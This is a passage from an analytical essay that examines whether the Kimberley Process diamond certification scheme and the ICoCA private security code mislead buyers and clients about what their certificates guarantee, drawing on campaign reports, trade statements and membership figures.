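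These were not conflict diamonds under the scheme's definition, because the killers served a government rather than a rebel army. Participants could only accuse Zimbabwe of failing to control its trade, a case IMPACT lists among those of apparent "serious non-compliance". They sent a monitor. According to a Human Rights Watch statement in Common Dreams' *Kimberley Process Halt Zimbabwe Diamond Trade* (2010), the monitor's preliminary report of March 2010 dealt mostly with technical aspects of mining and played down the abuses. In the same statement, a community leader said soldiers routinely forced people to dig and tortured those who refused. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, from June 2010, found that killings had become rarer but that the army still held most of the fields, despite the government's commitment to withdraw it.

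In June 2011 the scheme's chairman cleared two companies to export from Marange, and several campaign groups walked out of the meeting. That November the participants approved exports from named companies in Marange at a meeting in Kinshasa, which the civil society groups boycotted.

The industry can fairly reply that participants held up legal exports from Marange for two years, and then allowed them only from operations that had shown compliance. The World Diamond Council made this point in statements that the trade magazine JCK and Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) reproduce. Two years is a long time for a scheme with no mandate over state violence to keep a government from selling its diamonds. The killings also became rarer during those years, but Human Rights Watch was publishing its findings at the same time, and nobody can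 say whether the export ban or the findings mattered more. Diamonds were also smuggled out despite the ban. Ian Smillie, a campaigner who helped to create the scheme, wrote in 2011 that vast quantities of Zimbabwean stones crossed into Mozambique every day with the help of officials and soldiers.

Once exports resumed, Marange stones came with the same certificate as any others. The certificate was accurate, since no rebels were involved, but a shopper who took "conflict-free" to mean that nobody had died for the stone would have been badly wrong. The scheme usually left companies alone, but in the Kinshasa decision participants named the companies that could sell. According to Global Witness, some of these had links to senior figures in the ruling party. Charmian Gooch, a founder of that group, said the decision had turned conflict prevention into "a cynical corporate accreditation scheme".

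### Two founders leave

Global Witness, a London group that had exposed the trade in rebel diamonds in 1998, left the Kimberley Process on 5 December 2011. Marange finally prompted it to leave, but the group also said that participants had not dealt with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and had tolerated years of open rule-breaking by Venezuela.

Smillie had resigned in 2009 over the same three countries. Global Witness (2009) quotes his letter, in which he refused to contribute any longer to "a pretense that failure is success". According to his essay of December 2011, which Mines and Communities also carries, it became clear in 2006 that smugglers were taking all of Venezuela's diamonds out of the country. Participants argued and then accepted the government's assurance that mining would stop. Smillie also claimed that the governments of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Angola,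 Liberia and Sierra Leone could not say with any confidence where as much as half their exports came from. If he was right, peace lasted in several of these countries while their certificates were close to guesswork, which makes it harder to credit the certificates for the peace.

The World Diamond Council replied that Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela were both under suspension while others tried to improve their controls. Venezuela returned to the scheme in 2016.

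IMPACT left a year after that, on the last day of the 2017 plenary in Brisbane. In its speech to the plenary, IMPACT (2017) told delegates that consumers "are being sold something that is not real". Under its earlier name, Partnership Africa Canada, it had published the first report linking Sierra Leone's diamonds to the financing of its war. It objected more to how the scheme worked than to particular countries. Reformers had failed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds in 2012, and governments including South Africa, India, China and Russia had blocked attempts to write human rights into the minimum standards. Participants had expelled only one member, the Republic of Congo in 2004. After civil society groups boycotted the United Arab Emirates' year as chair in 2016 over what they considered lax import checks in Dubai, the chair and other governments publicly attacked them.

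IMPACT nevertheless accepted, in a briefing from the same month, that conflict diamonds had fallen from as much as 15 percent of world production in the 1990s to less than 1 percent, and that the scheme may have restored consumers' confidence. But it thought that buyers trusted the certificate for things it did not cover, which is close to the definition of laundering used here.

### Two official cases in more than twenty years

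IPIS and its co-authors note that participants have officially found conflict diamonds in only two countries. These were Côte d'Ivoire, in the second half of the 2000s, and the Central African Republic, where the finding stood from 2013 until 2024. The Central African case is the fairest test of the scheme because the stones met its own definition, so nobody could argue that the matter was outside its mandate.

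The definition of conflict diamonds caused trouble even in the Central African Republic. Armed groups were already preying on diamond diggers there in 2009 and 2010, but participants did nothing because the groups were not then fighting the government, according to *Real Care is Rare* (2019) by the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaigners inside the scheme. An embargo followed only after the same groups joined forces and overthrew the government in March 2013. The scheme was meant to cut off rebels' money, but its definition prevented it from acting until these groups were strong enough to challenge the government. It is impossible to know whether earlier action would have stopped them.

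UN experts estimated that after the embargo began, smugglers took about 140,000 carats of diamonds, worth $24 million, out of the country between May 2013 and October 2014. On its website, the Kimberley Process instead attributed the end of exports in 2013 to a halt in production. Both accounts can be true only if the smugglers were selling old stock. In 2016, IMPACT researchers traced stones into Cameroon, a Kimberley Process participant, and from there into the legal trade, where any Cameroonian certificate for them is false.

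Few diamonds would have carried such certificates. At the UN experts' rate, about 93,000 carats a year were leaving the Central African Republic. India alone imported roughly 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026), so the smuggled stones would have equaled less than 0.1 percent of that one country's imports. A shopper was very unlikely to buy one, but the trade still mattered to people living under the armed groups, because $24 million can pay for many rifles.

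The embargo also hurt people it was supposed to help. A digger who can no longer sell to a licensed dealer has to sell to a smuggler, who will probably pay less because of the risk. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which has pressed for tougher action on most things, came to see the form of the embargo as a mistake. In its closing speech at the 2025 plenary, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), it argued that embargoes without strong supporting measures feed smuggling and violence. Participants had already moved partly in this direction by letting one of the country's main diamond zones resume certified exports while keeping the embargo elsewhere.

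The scheme is reluctant to punish its members, and suspension, almost its only serious penalty, hurts poor diggers first. A government that votes against suspending a neighbour may be protecting a friend, but it may also want to avoid the kind of harm that suspension did in the Central African Republic.

### Russia

Russia mines nearly a third of the world's diamonds, and the state owns 33 percent of Alrosa, the largest producer of rough stones. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked the Kimberley Process to examine whether Russian diamonds were funding the war. The United States, Britain and others supported the request. TRT World reports that the 2023 plenary was the first to end without an agreed communiqué, because Russia would not accept a text that acknowledged Ukraine's request.

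The Russian position has some basis in the rules, since the definition of conflict diamonds covers only those that finance rebels and their allies. Alexander Repkin of the Russian foreign ministry accused Western states of trying to turn the scheme into a means of pressuring sovereign countries. Whatever his motives, suspending Russia, which supplies a third of the world's diamonds, would have had far greater consequences than suspending Côte d'Ivoire. Participants may not trade with outsiders, so India's cutting workshops, which employ over a million people, would have lost that supply immediately.

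But Ukraine had asked only for an examination. A scheme that can't put such a request on its agenda, or even record it, can't tell buyers whether the diamonds are paying for the war, yet it still certifies them. The following April the UN General Assembly adopted its usual resolution supporting the Kimberley Process by consensus. Russia and the Western states both backed it because everyone wanted to keep the scheme, although they no longer agreed on its purpose.

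### Dubai and New Delhi

Attempts to change the definition of conflict diamonds have repeatedly come close and failed. In 2019 the president of the World Diamond Council said a new text was tantalisingly close, but the plenary in New Delhi did not agree on it. In 2022 his successor told delegates in Gaborone that failure was "not an option", but they did not reach agreement either. In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed its own wording. An agreement looked possible when participants met in Dubai that November.

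Accounts of the text differ. At the start of the meeting, Jewellery Monthly listed violence by state actors among the things it would cover. The package that the World Diamond Council described after the talks collapsed was narrower. According to Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, it would have extended the definition to militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military and security companies and other non-state groups, and added "systematic or widespread violence" to the acts covered. Western governments wanted state forces in as well. Applied to the cases above, the versions would probably come out as follows:

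| Case | Definition in force | Package covering non-state groups | Package that also covers state forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel mines in the Central African Republic from 2013 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Armed groups preying on diggers there, 2009–2010 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Wagner mercenaries' diamond trade | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Army killings at Marange, 2008 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
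| Diamonds that help to fund Russia's war | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

The narrower package would have helped people threatened by militias, but it would not have covered Marange or Russia, the two cases that have most damaged the scheme's reputation.

Each side blamed the other. The World Diamond Council regretted that a few participants had demanded something impossible. It argued that the scheme "is not a political or a security body" and cannot judge what states do. The Civil Society Coalition, which attended but had no vote, said that vetoes had come "from all sides". It most strongly criticized the governments that spoke for mining communities while resisting any mention of soldiers and police.

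A year later the council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, opened the next plenary in New Delhi by asking for "a decision on two words". IDEX Online reports that he wanted no more reform cycles. ANI (2026), citing an Indian government release, lists four decisions from the meeting, which closed on 4 December 2026: a funding mechanism for the scheme's secretariat until 2029, the secretariat's budget for 2027, a rule on leadership when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. The list does not include a new definition. VanderLinden had also asked for a communiqué, which participants agree on jointly, but the outcomes appeared in a statement from the Indian chair.

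These decisions have some substance. Campaigners included a small professional secretariat in the reforms they demanded in 2011, and IMPACT was still asking for a permanent one when it left. For most of its life, the scheme had no permanent staff, and its files passed from one chair to the next every year. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) adds that the monitoring group finished six reports on review visits and that participants submitted 54 annual reports for 2025, which would mean about six of the 60 participants sent none.

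### How the rules produce this record

Consensus voting gives every government a veto. Suppose each of 60 governments independently has a 98 percent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that all 60 accept it is only about 30 percent, and it falls below 5 percent if each government's chance is 95 percent. Real governments bargain and move in blocs, which may improve the odds, but blocs can also deadlock. Many African producers would accept a wider definition of conflict diamonds as long as it did not cover governments, but Western states would accept only one that did. Either bloc could veto the other's text, so the 2003 wording remained in place after a meeting at which, by the World Diamond Council's account, a majority wanted to expand it.

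The same veto applies to findings of fact, and even the accused government can use it. In Dubai, the Civil Society Coalition asked how participants could ever declare a stone a conflict diamond under a new definition when somebody would veto the declaration. Widening the definition without changing the voting rule might therefore change only what "conflict-free" is supposed to guarantee.

Following one stone shows the other weaknesses. A digger in an embargoed district sells it to a trader, who carries it across the border. A dealer there declares it as local production, and the neighbouring government issues a certificate that names the wrong country of origin. The dealer sells it to a trading house in a centre such as Dubai. A customs officer could still notice that a country with few mines is exporting too many diamonds. But the trading house mixes the stone with others and exports the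 parcel with a "mixed origin" certificate, which need not list any countries, so that evidence is lost. The parcel goes to India, where workers cut and polish more than 90 percent of the world's diamonds. Once cut, the stone no longer needs a certificate. A jeweller in London who wants to know its origin can ask for an invoice with a warranty, but the seller bases that warranty on what the previous seller said.

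Review visits are supposed to catch the false declaration near the start of this chain. The Civil Society Coalition complains that some countries have gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that others have never requested one. The review teams' reports are confidential, so a newspaper or a jeweller can't use them to put pressure on the government concerned. IPIS and its co-authors attribute this to governments' incentives. A government that admits to weak controls casts doubt on its own certificates and therefore on its exports, and the governments reviewing it will one day be reviewed themselves. The governments that issue the certificates also decide together how closely to scrutinise them.

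### "Conflict-free" in the shop

In the analysis cited above, the Civil Society Coalition, IPIS and IMPACT accuse the scheme of greenwashing. Brad Brooks-Rubin, once the American government's lead official on the Kimberley Process, also contributed to the analysis. They argue that the scheme does more to hide problems than to solve them, and that its illusion of progress has drawn attention away from newer methods that require companies to look for risks in their own supply chains and report what they find. In its 2019 report, the coalition said that shoppers rely on a certificate that may "whitewash" the diamond. Marange is one example. Another is from autumn 2018, when Angolan security forces reportedly used mass violence to drive thousands of Congolese diggers out of the country and the Kimberley Process said nothing about it.

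The charge holds only if someone is telling buyers that the certificate means more than it does, and many are. Kimberley Process' *Information for business*, the scheme's own advice to companies, states that each certificate "guarantees that the diamonds are conflict-free" and calls it a critical part of "ethical compliance". AWDC's *The Kimberley Process*, a page from the Antwerp trade body, says the industry's warranties carry the guarantee on to jewellery, "from mine to finger". BNT Diamonds' *Certified diamond*, written for people who buy stones as an investment, offers "100% guaranteed conflict-free gemstones" and then explains the Kimberley Process. None of these passages, as quoted, mentions that the guarantee concerns only rebels.

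Some sellers describe the scheme more carefully. Brilliant Earth's *Kimberley Process Not Conflict Free* tells buyers that it relies on export documents rather than independent verification, and lists the narrow definition of conflict diamonds among its limitations. A jeweller with something better to sell can profit from such candour, but the description is correct.

Sellers' pages show what the trade tells people, but they are weaker evidence of what people believe. *‘Blood diamond’ agreement fails consumers, says NGO* (Sanderson, 2018) reports that Joanne Lebert, IMPACT's director, told the Financial Times that the public wrongly thinks the problem is solved. She offered no survey, however, and cynical shoppers may dismiss everything sellers say. At most, we can say that an ordinary reader who believed these pages would think too highly of the certificate.

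### What 99.8 percent counts

The Kimberley Process has claimed on its website that 99.8 percent of the world's diamonds "come from conflict-free sources", and sellers quote this number more often than any other. Another of its pages, *KP Basics*, gives 99.8 percent as the members' share of world production, which is what the figure originally meant. An early text that EDGE Funders reproduces uses it in this sense, when the scheme had 45 participants. NewsDay's *More than 99% of diamond trade conflict free* (2013) repeats it for 54 members, and Hindustan Times' *India to take charge of UN-backed Kimberley Process on January 1* (2025) repeats it for 86 countries. The figure has not changed because it measures who has joined, and it would stay the same even if rebels held half the members' mines.

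The trade press and jewelers often change the meaning of the 99.8 percent figure. Rapaport's *Debunking False Claims About Diamonds*, which aims to correct consumers' myths, says that more than 99.8 percent of diamonds are "certified conflict-free". Geoffrey's Diamonds' *What is the KP* and Chalmers Jewelers' *The Kimberley Process* both tell customers that participants "actively prevent 99.8% of the worldwide trade", which literally means that they block almost all trade in diamonds. The Indian Express printed the same sentence in 2026 and attributed it to the Kimberley Process. Those who copied the sentence seem not to have considered what it meant.

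Yet the claim sellers are trying to make is roughly true. The Kimberley Process puts conflict diamonds below 0.1 percent of production, and critics put them below 1 percent in 2017. By either estimate, more than 99 percent of diamonds are conflict-free under the scheme's definition, which counts only diamonds that fund rebel armies.

The size of the improvement depends on how common conflict diamonds were before, which is uncertain. Rapaport puts their share in the 1990s at anywhere from less than 1.5 percent to as much as 15 percent. If the higher figure is right, the trade has cleaned itself up dramatically, but if the lower one is right, most diamonds were always conflict-free in this sense and the industry has been taking credit for a rather small change. Gooch said that the diamond wars had ended "for a range of reasons".

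If the definition of conflict diamonds included those that help to fund Russia's war, the conflict-free share would drop from over 99 percent to about two-thirds.

### The strongest replies

The World Diamond Council has long wanted a wider definition of conflict diamonds. This is some evidence against the view that the industry designed the scheme to win praise with little effort, since an industry satisfied with a lax standard would not spend years asking for a stricter one. In Mining Weekly's *Global Witness says more needs to be done*, the council calls itself openly critical of the scheme's failure to deal with grave abuses outside civil wars. It had also rewritten its System of Warranties to refer to human rights and labour standards.

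A less flattering reading is also possible. Laboratory-grown stones now compete with mined ones on ethics as well as price, so the industry needs a label that younger buyers will believe. Global Witness questioned whether the council's statements were empty words meant to improve a damaged image. The package that the council defended in 2025 would have put the new duties on militias and mercenaries but not on the governments that license its members' mines. The council's warranties still lacked independent verification when Global Witness left. Gooch alleged that the industry had initially escaped regulation by promising a serious system of supply-chain control and had then delivered these warranties. If she was right, the industry clearly pre-empted regulation, but this is a campaigner's allegation, and it includes no example of a law that a government dropped because of the promise.

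The argument from livelihoods deserves more weight than critics usually give it. About 1.5 million people dig for diamonds by hand. The Kimberley Process estimates that a tenth of Sierra Leone's population relies on the trade, and reports that in 2006, three years into the scheme, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had its best year for diamond exports in a century. According to Rapaport, diamond mining makes up a third of Botswana's economy. India's ambassador was partly defending his own country's diamond cutters when he told a UN meeting that supply-chain standards should not become "disguised barriers to trade for developing countries", but his concern was valid. Large mining companies can pay for audits and tracking software, but people who dig by hand can't, and rules that shut them out of legal trade lead them to sell to smugglers.

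All this is a good argument against embargoes and standards that only rich firms can meet, but it does little to justify telling shoppers that the certificate is an ethical guarantee. It would support that practice only if honest labels would drive buyers away from mined diamonds altogether, which is possible and would hurt Botswana as well as Zimbabwe. The Civil Society Coalition takes that risk seriously, warning that synthetic stones can bring nothing to the communities that live on diamonds. It and IPIS want companies to investigate their supply chains continuously, publish the results and fix what they can, rather than wait for a yes-or-no verdict on a whole country. They admit that such efforts have been uneven and at times disappointing in other minerals.

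### What the critics gained by leaving

In 2011 the World Diamond Council told Global Witness, "You cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged." The groups that left did give up the chance to sit on working groups and join review missions, and so lost access to reports that the public can't see. After IMPACT left, only one international organisation remained inside, alongside local groups that in several countries face intimidation at home and have less protection abroad.

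The departures did not bring reform. The definition of conflict diamonds was the same after 2011, after 2017 and at the end of 2026. The groups that stayed achieved slightly more. After more than eight years of pushing, the coalition had brought its phrase about systematic or widespread violence close to consensus by the Dubai meeting, but the phrase failed there along with everything else under negotiation. The departures may have helped by frightening the industry into supporting a wider definition. The World Diamond Council did criticize the scheme more loudly afterwards, but competition from laboratory-grown diamonds also increased, and the record does not show how much either contributed.

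IMPACT also kept much of its work after leaving, though it lost its seat. It continued to work with the coalition and with participating governments, and advised Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone on a joint plan to improve their controls. Global Witness turned to pressing companies directly.

The clearest aim of both groups was to stop lending their names to the scheme. A scheme that campaigners helped to found looks more trustworthy than one run by governments and traders, and critics who stay in it add to that trust whatever they say in meetings. Withdrawing a name proved difficult. *KP Basics*, in a version that lists Russia as the chair for 2020, still gave "Partnership-Africa Canada" as an example of the civil society organisations that participate in the scheme, although IMPACT had dropped that name and left the scheme more than two years before.

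## The private security code in practice

ICoCA can expel a single company, whereas the Kimberley Process usually has to suspend a whole country. But that power is of little use unless ICoCA knows how the company's guards behave.

### How a company earns a certificate

A security company can join ICoCA as an affiliate, a transitional member or a certified member. At every level, ICoCA checks the company's background before admitting it, and the company commits to the Code and pays dues and reports on itself each year. Only certified members have to pass an outside audit. Many companies start at a lower level and move up, according to ICoCA's *Q1* (2026), the minutes of its April 2026 board meeting. Some affiliates stay at that level because they can't get the necessary certificate or because their clients don't ask for one.

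To be certified, a company first hires an auditor, known as a certification body, from ICoCA's approved list. ICoCA's *Certification* names three standards the auditor may apply: ISO 18788 and the American standard PSC.1 for guards on land, and ISO 28007 for armed guards on ships. These standards deal mainly with management. For instance, an auditor looks for written rules on the use of force and evidence that the company trains guards in them and records incidents. ICoCA then examines the company's policies itself. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *General Assembly of Intl Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*, ICoCA's board decides what else a company must disclose about its effect on human rights.

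By June 2025 ICoCA had approved 15 certification bodies, up from eight in 2023, according to ICoCA's *Q2* (2026). ICoCA says it turns others away because many "do not operate to high, rigorous standards". Five of the 15 are accredited to one of the security standards, so a national accreditation body regularly checks that they apply it correctly. The other ten have only a general accreditation as auditors of management systems. No accreditation body checks how they apply the security standard, so ICoCA tests their competence itself.

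Critics doubt that auditors, or the bodies that accredit them, know enough about human rights to judge a security company. An auditor may see that a company keeps a complaints register but not be able to tell whether villagers dare to use it. The company also picks its own auditor from the list, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system there.

A certificate may not cover everything a company does. *CIS 10 Certification of the Management Systems of Private Security Companies*, guidance from the British accreditation body UKAS, requires each certificate to name the services, sites and areas that the auditor has certified. A company could advertise a certificate for its guards in one country without mentioning its convoys in another, much as the cruise line in Lyon and Maxwell's example did with its ships. The guidance also deals with places where an audit would create an intolerable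 risk, and guards probably use force more often in those places.

### Monitoring and complaints

After a company joins, ICoCA monitors it through the company's annual self-assessment, remote tracking, site visits and reports from ICoCA's civil society members. ICoCA's *Monitoring* describes planned visits and spot checks that follow complaints, but ICoCA cannot afford many of them. Its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts travel spending in 2024 at about 77,000 Swiss francs, less than 500 francs for each of the roughly 160 companies then in the association. ICoCA had about ten full-time staff. The report describes trips to Ukraine, Egypt, Brazil and elsewhere, but many were for conferences, training or meeting prospective members, and it gives no total for field missions.

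Anyone who has suffered harm, or has reason to think a company has broken the Code or is about to, may complain to ICoCA. Its staff acknowledge the complaint, keep it confidential and do nothing without the consent of the person concerned. They work in English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and may ask a civil society member for help with other languages. The lack of Arabic is a serious gap, because Iraq has more member companies than any other country.

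The Code also requires each company to run its own grievance procedure, so a villager beaten by a guard may end up complaining to the guard's employer. ICoCA's *Interpretive Guidance* (2020) tells companies to put someone in charge of the investigation, protect complainants and their families, establish what happened, decide on a remedy and allow an appeal.

ICoCA received 14 complaints in 2025, ten of them against member companies. By its own count it received two in 2023, and its *Member Monitoring 2022 Summary* (2023) reports five for 2022. The annual report gives nine for 2025, perhaps because its reporting year ended in October. ICoCA rejected another nine complaints because they concerned organisations that were not private security companies.

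These numbers are tiny for companies that work in more than 100 countries and sea areas. The guards may behave well, or few of the people they might hurt may have heard of ICoCA. The second explanation seems likely to be at least partly right, because the complaints include disputes over contracts and unpaid wages, and a guard is more likely than a passer-by to know which organisation his employer belongs to.

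ICoCA's list of concerns about misconduct by personnel grew from five at the end of 2023 to 15 at the end of 2025. The increase may reflect worse conduct, closer monitoring or more companies to monitor.

ICoCA ended one company's membership in 2025 and five in 2022. One of the five had failed to cooperate in good faith. ICoCA does not explain the others, except to say that none was removed only for failing to submit a self-assessment. Some may have stopped paying or gone out of business. ICoCA publishes no figure for suspensions. These totals do not show that it has ever expelled a company because of violence by its guards.

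Because ICoCA publishes totals and keeps individual complaints confidential, outsiders can't follow a complaint from allegation to remedy. Its account of North Mara, a mine in Tanzania run by Barrick, comes closest to allowing this. In April 2024, UN human rights experts wrote a letter that alleged abuses there and mentioned the ICoCA-certified company that guards the mine. ICoCA staff visited that December, talked to guards, managers, police, civil society groups and local people, and found no credible evidence that the security company had taken part in abuses.

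The finding may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it. ICoCA gave its detailed report to Barrick and the security company, and the published summary does not name the security company. ICoCA also reviewed only the private guards, not the police. If a guard caught a trespasser and handed him to officers who then beat him, ICoCA could clear the guard's employer without anyone having established what happened to the man. ICoCA called this its first field-based review. The UN letter prompted it, 11 years after the association began.

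ICoCA tells the public much more about its successes than about complaints. By April 2026, it had written up more than ten examples of good practice for its Responsible Security Awards. Staff travelled to Albania and Kenya to document two of the companies, and ICoCA was looking for sponsors to pay about £20,000 for each detailed case study. Publishing good cases in full and complaints only as totals fits Lyon and Maxwell's definition of greenwash rather well, even if the case studies are entirely true. ICoCA's plans for the coming year include more public reporting on monitoring and complaints.

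### Seven hundred signatures and 99 companies

Signing the Code was much easier than joining the association. Xe Services, formerly Blackwater, was among the first 58 companies to sign, in November 2010 (Jordans 2010, *Private security companies sign code of conduct*, Associated Press). Three years after the Nisour Square shooting in Baghdad, the company accepted a code under which guards may not use "superior orders" to excuse a killing. The promise was easy to make because ICoCA did not exist until 2013, so nobody was going to check compliance.

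If Xe hoped to launder its reputation by signing the Code, the early coverage probably didn't help. RFE/RL recounted the Baghdad shooting in its report on the signing. Amnesty International USA's *Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers Endorsed in Geneva* listed the well-known signatories and added "even Xe (formerly known as Blackwater)". Devon Chaffee of the campaign group Human Rights First called the Code a strong document but warned that its value would depend on enforcement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *58 Firms Sign Historic International Code of Conduct for Private Security Services*. Clients may have been easier to impress, and their opinion mattered more to Xe's income.

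Few of the Code's 700 or so signatories joined ICoCA. *A step too far*, an essay by Kinsey, a defence scholar at King's College London, and Mayer, a retired American colonel, puts ICoCA's membership at no more than 115 companies at its height. By December 2021 it had 66 members and 32 affiliates, though the essay elsewhere gives the total as 99 companies. IHRB counted a little over 140 members in October 2014, so the two sources must use different counting methods, but on either count at least four out of five signatories did not join.

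Some companies had surely closed or left the business as American forces withdrew from Iraq and later Afghanistan. But that can't explain most of the gap, which already existed in October 2014, about a year after ICoCA opened. That was too soon for four-fifths of the industry to have disappeared.

Fees don't explain it well either. In 2024 companies paid about 650,000 francs in annual dues, or roughly 4,000 francs each. That is a small sum for a company that guards embassies, though not for a local firm in Burundi. An audit costs extra, but most companies that had already paid for one still didn't join. Kinsey and Mayer found that only a third of the companies certified to a recognised standard belonged to ICoCA.

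Those companies may have gone without ICoCA membership simply because their clients did not require it, although they may also have wanted to avoid its monitoring and complaints procedure. Kinsey and Mayer write that the US Defense Department preferred to rely on the standards alone, so a company that worked mainly for the American military could get little from ICoCA except scrutiny. The later growth in membership supports the first explanation. ICoCA's staff told the board in April 2026 that clients' tendering requirements largely drove the growth, especially in Iraq and Somalia, and that clients account for about 90 percent of market demand.

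ICoCA puts that growth at nearly 18 percent a year since 2022. Kinsey and Mayer's figures for December 2021, set beside ICoCA's for November 2025, imply about 16 percent:

| | December 2021 | November 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional and certified members | 66 | 107 | 62% |
| Affiliates | 32 | 70 | 119% |
| All companies | 98 | 177 | 81% |

The number of affiliates, which need no outside audit, more than doubled. The most recent figures nevertheless weigh against the conclusion that ICoCA grew by lowering its requirements for using its name. The number of certified members rose from 66 in January 2025 to 85 in November, while the number of affiliates fell slightly. Since only 11 companies joined as certified members during the reporting year, at least eight others must have moved up from a lower level. By April 2026 ICoCA had 189 companies and had certified more than half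 of them.

### What membership is worth

ICoCA is open about the commercial benefit of joining. Its *Private Security Companies*, a page written to recruit members, says that governments require "ICoCA Certification, Membership and Affiliation" when they invite bids, and that joining "opens up these business opportunities". The page does not mention the United Nations, where IHRB found a similar requirement in 2014. ICoCA's *Certification* also lists private clients that require or prefer membership or certification, including the tobacco company Philip Morris International and the bank ABN Amro. Every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline must be a member.

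Companies also value their clients' confidence or approval. Five of the ten companies with testimonials in ICoCA's *Promoting Responsible Private Security* mention it. A manager at Sentinel, in Iraq, writes that ICoCA's guidance led to "more robust internal policies". His is one of the few testimonials to describe a change in the company, though it too concerns policies rather than what guards do.

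The word "Affiliation" on the recruitment page matters to the laundering charge because, if a government accepts affiliates, a company can win a contract through ICoCA without any outside auditor having examined it. Whether this misleads the client depends on what the client thinks an affiliate is. In a text for companies that follow the Voluntary Principles, another set of commitments on security and human rights, ICoCA describes both members and affiliates as "independently assessed against the Code". Elsewhere it tells clients that only certification provides independent third-party verification. The two statements are compatible if "independently" refers to ICoCA's own checks, but a procurement officer could easily miss the distinction.

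Companies that hire guards can also become ICoCA observers. ICoCA had 82 observers in 2025, including several multinationals, and did not charge observers in 2024. Observers must state their support for the association, but it has no formal rule about their past conduct and looks only for major problems such as criminal activity. In 2026 some board members were uneasy about one applicant, and the board agreed to return to the question. ICoCA staff suggested asking applicants for better evidence of commitment, such as procurement documents that mention the association.

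A mining or oil company could use observer status as an easy way to look responsible. But observers also let ICoCA into places it might not otherwise see. TotalEnergies invited it to visit its operations in Uganda, which ICoCA's head of communications said would not have happened several years earlier. The arrangement is worth having if ICoCA is willing to report what it finds on such visits, even when the host won't like it.

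### Systems and practices

The strongest evidence that certification launders reputations in private security is that ICoCA describes its certificate in two different ways. In the notes to its accounts, it describes certifying companies' "management systems and policies". On its website, it tells clients that certification gives assurance that a company's "procedures and practices comply with the Code". Clients are therefore paying for good practice, but the audit mainly examines policies.

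ICoCA responds that certification is only part of what it does, and that monitoring, self-assessment and complaints cover practice. That describes the design fairly, but the more ambitious claim, to cover practice, then depends on the weakest part of the system, a few site visits and a complaints procedure that received 14 complaints in its busiest recent year.

In April 2026, a board member asked how often recertification revealed problems. The staff replied that significant issues were rare because ICoCA monitors companies continuously and those companies have met the requirements before. Auditors in Gujarat also reported few violations until independent engineers repeated their measurements. Without a similar check on security audits, a low failure rate is as consistent with lenient auditors as with good companies.

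Subcontracting creates another gap, which ICoCA acknowledges. A certified company may win a contract because of its certificate and then give part of the work to a smaller firm that has none. The client believes it has hired certified guards, but some of them work for a firm ICoCA has never examined. In 2026 ICoCA's staff listed closer oversight of subcontracting among the organization's priorities.

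### The wider code of 2021

In December 2021 ICoCA voted to extend the Code to many more services. The original text covered guarding people and property, and any other work that required staff to carry a weapon. According to Kinsey and Mayer, the new definition adds running prisons, detaining and searching people, managing crowds, protecting ships, training security staff, supporting armed forces and operating weapons systems. The Code also now applies wherever there is a risk of human rights abuses or harm to civilians, not only where the state has lost control.

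Kinsey and Mayer think this could make private combat respectable. The Code lets guards use force only to defend themselves or others, which the ICRC does not regard as taking part in hostilities. A contractor who operates a weapons system for an army will probably have to attack, so they argue that the Code now contradicts itself. Companies such as Russia's Wagner group could then claim to do the same kind of work as ICoCA's members. A weak government might also point to a contractor's membership instead of supervising the contractor, and deny responsibility if something went wrong.

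They attribute the decision to money, citing statements by ICoCA's director that the change was meant to bring in more members and therefore more revenue. They also object that the original Code allowed such an expansion only once standards for the new services existed. This second objection seems hard to answer, because if an auditor has assessed only a company's guard services, the certificate is no evidence of how the company runs a prison.

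The argument about combat is weaker. Regulating an activity doesn't mean approving of it, and Kinsey and Mayer themselves note that the Montreux Document already covered detention, training and weapons systems. If the limits on force still stand, a member that went on the attack would be breaking the Code, and ICoCA could expel it. The danger is that ICoCA would fail to notice the breach or do nothing about it. Its record so far leaves unclear whether it would act.

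Kinsey and Mayer also warned that the association might fail by moving too far from its core work. Membership has since grown by about four-fifths, and ICoCA's annual report describes its companies as providers of land and maritime security and consultancy, not combat. But in 2024 the association spent about 266,000 francs more than it received, which left 236,000 in reserve, too little to cover another deficit of that size.

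### What defenders can point to

The claim that ICoCA raises the industry's minimum standard is strongest in Iraq, where most of the larger security companies now belong to it. When most large competitors have accepted a rule, it can change what clients expect and what a company must do to get work. In Latin America, Kinsey and Mayer counted only 13 ICoCA members among 16,000 security companies, probably too few to have affected the minimum standard there.

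Vetting and training are the most plausible ways for membership to change conduct. The Code requires both and commits companies to report incidents in which they use force. One board member estimated that about 85 percent of personnel in the industry are veterans, and people who have fought in a war may need help adjusting to a job in which firing is a last resort. In November 2024 ICoCA and a local trade association trained more than 70 security company leaders in Uganda, where guards may carry lethal weapons, but attendance does not measure how guards behave afterwards.

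The complaints procedure looks better when compared with the alternatives. ICoCA notes that courts have convicted very few companies of complicity in abuses by private guards, so most victims get no remedy. For them, an office in Geneva that answers their letters is an improvement. ICoCA has also begun to help victims reach the courts. With EU funding, it and several partner organisations are training local groups in six countries to document abuses and sue companies that use private security. This work suggests that ICoCA does not exist only to protect the industry's reputation.

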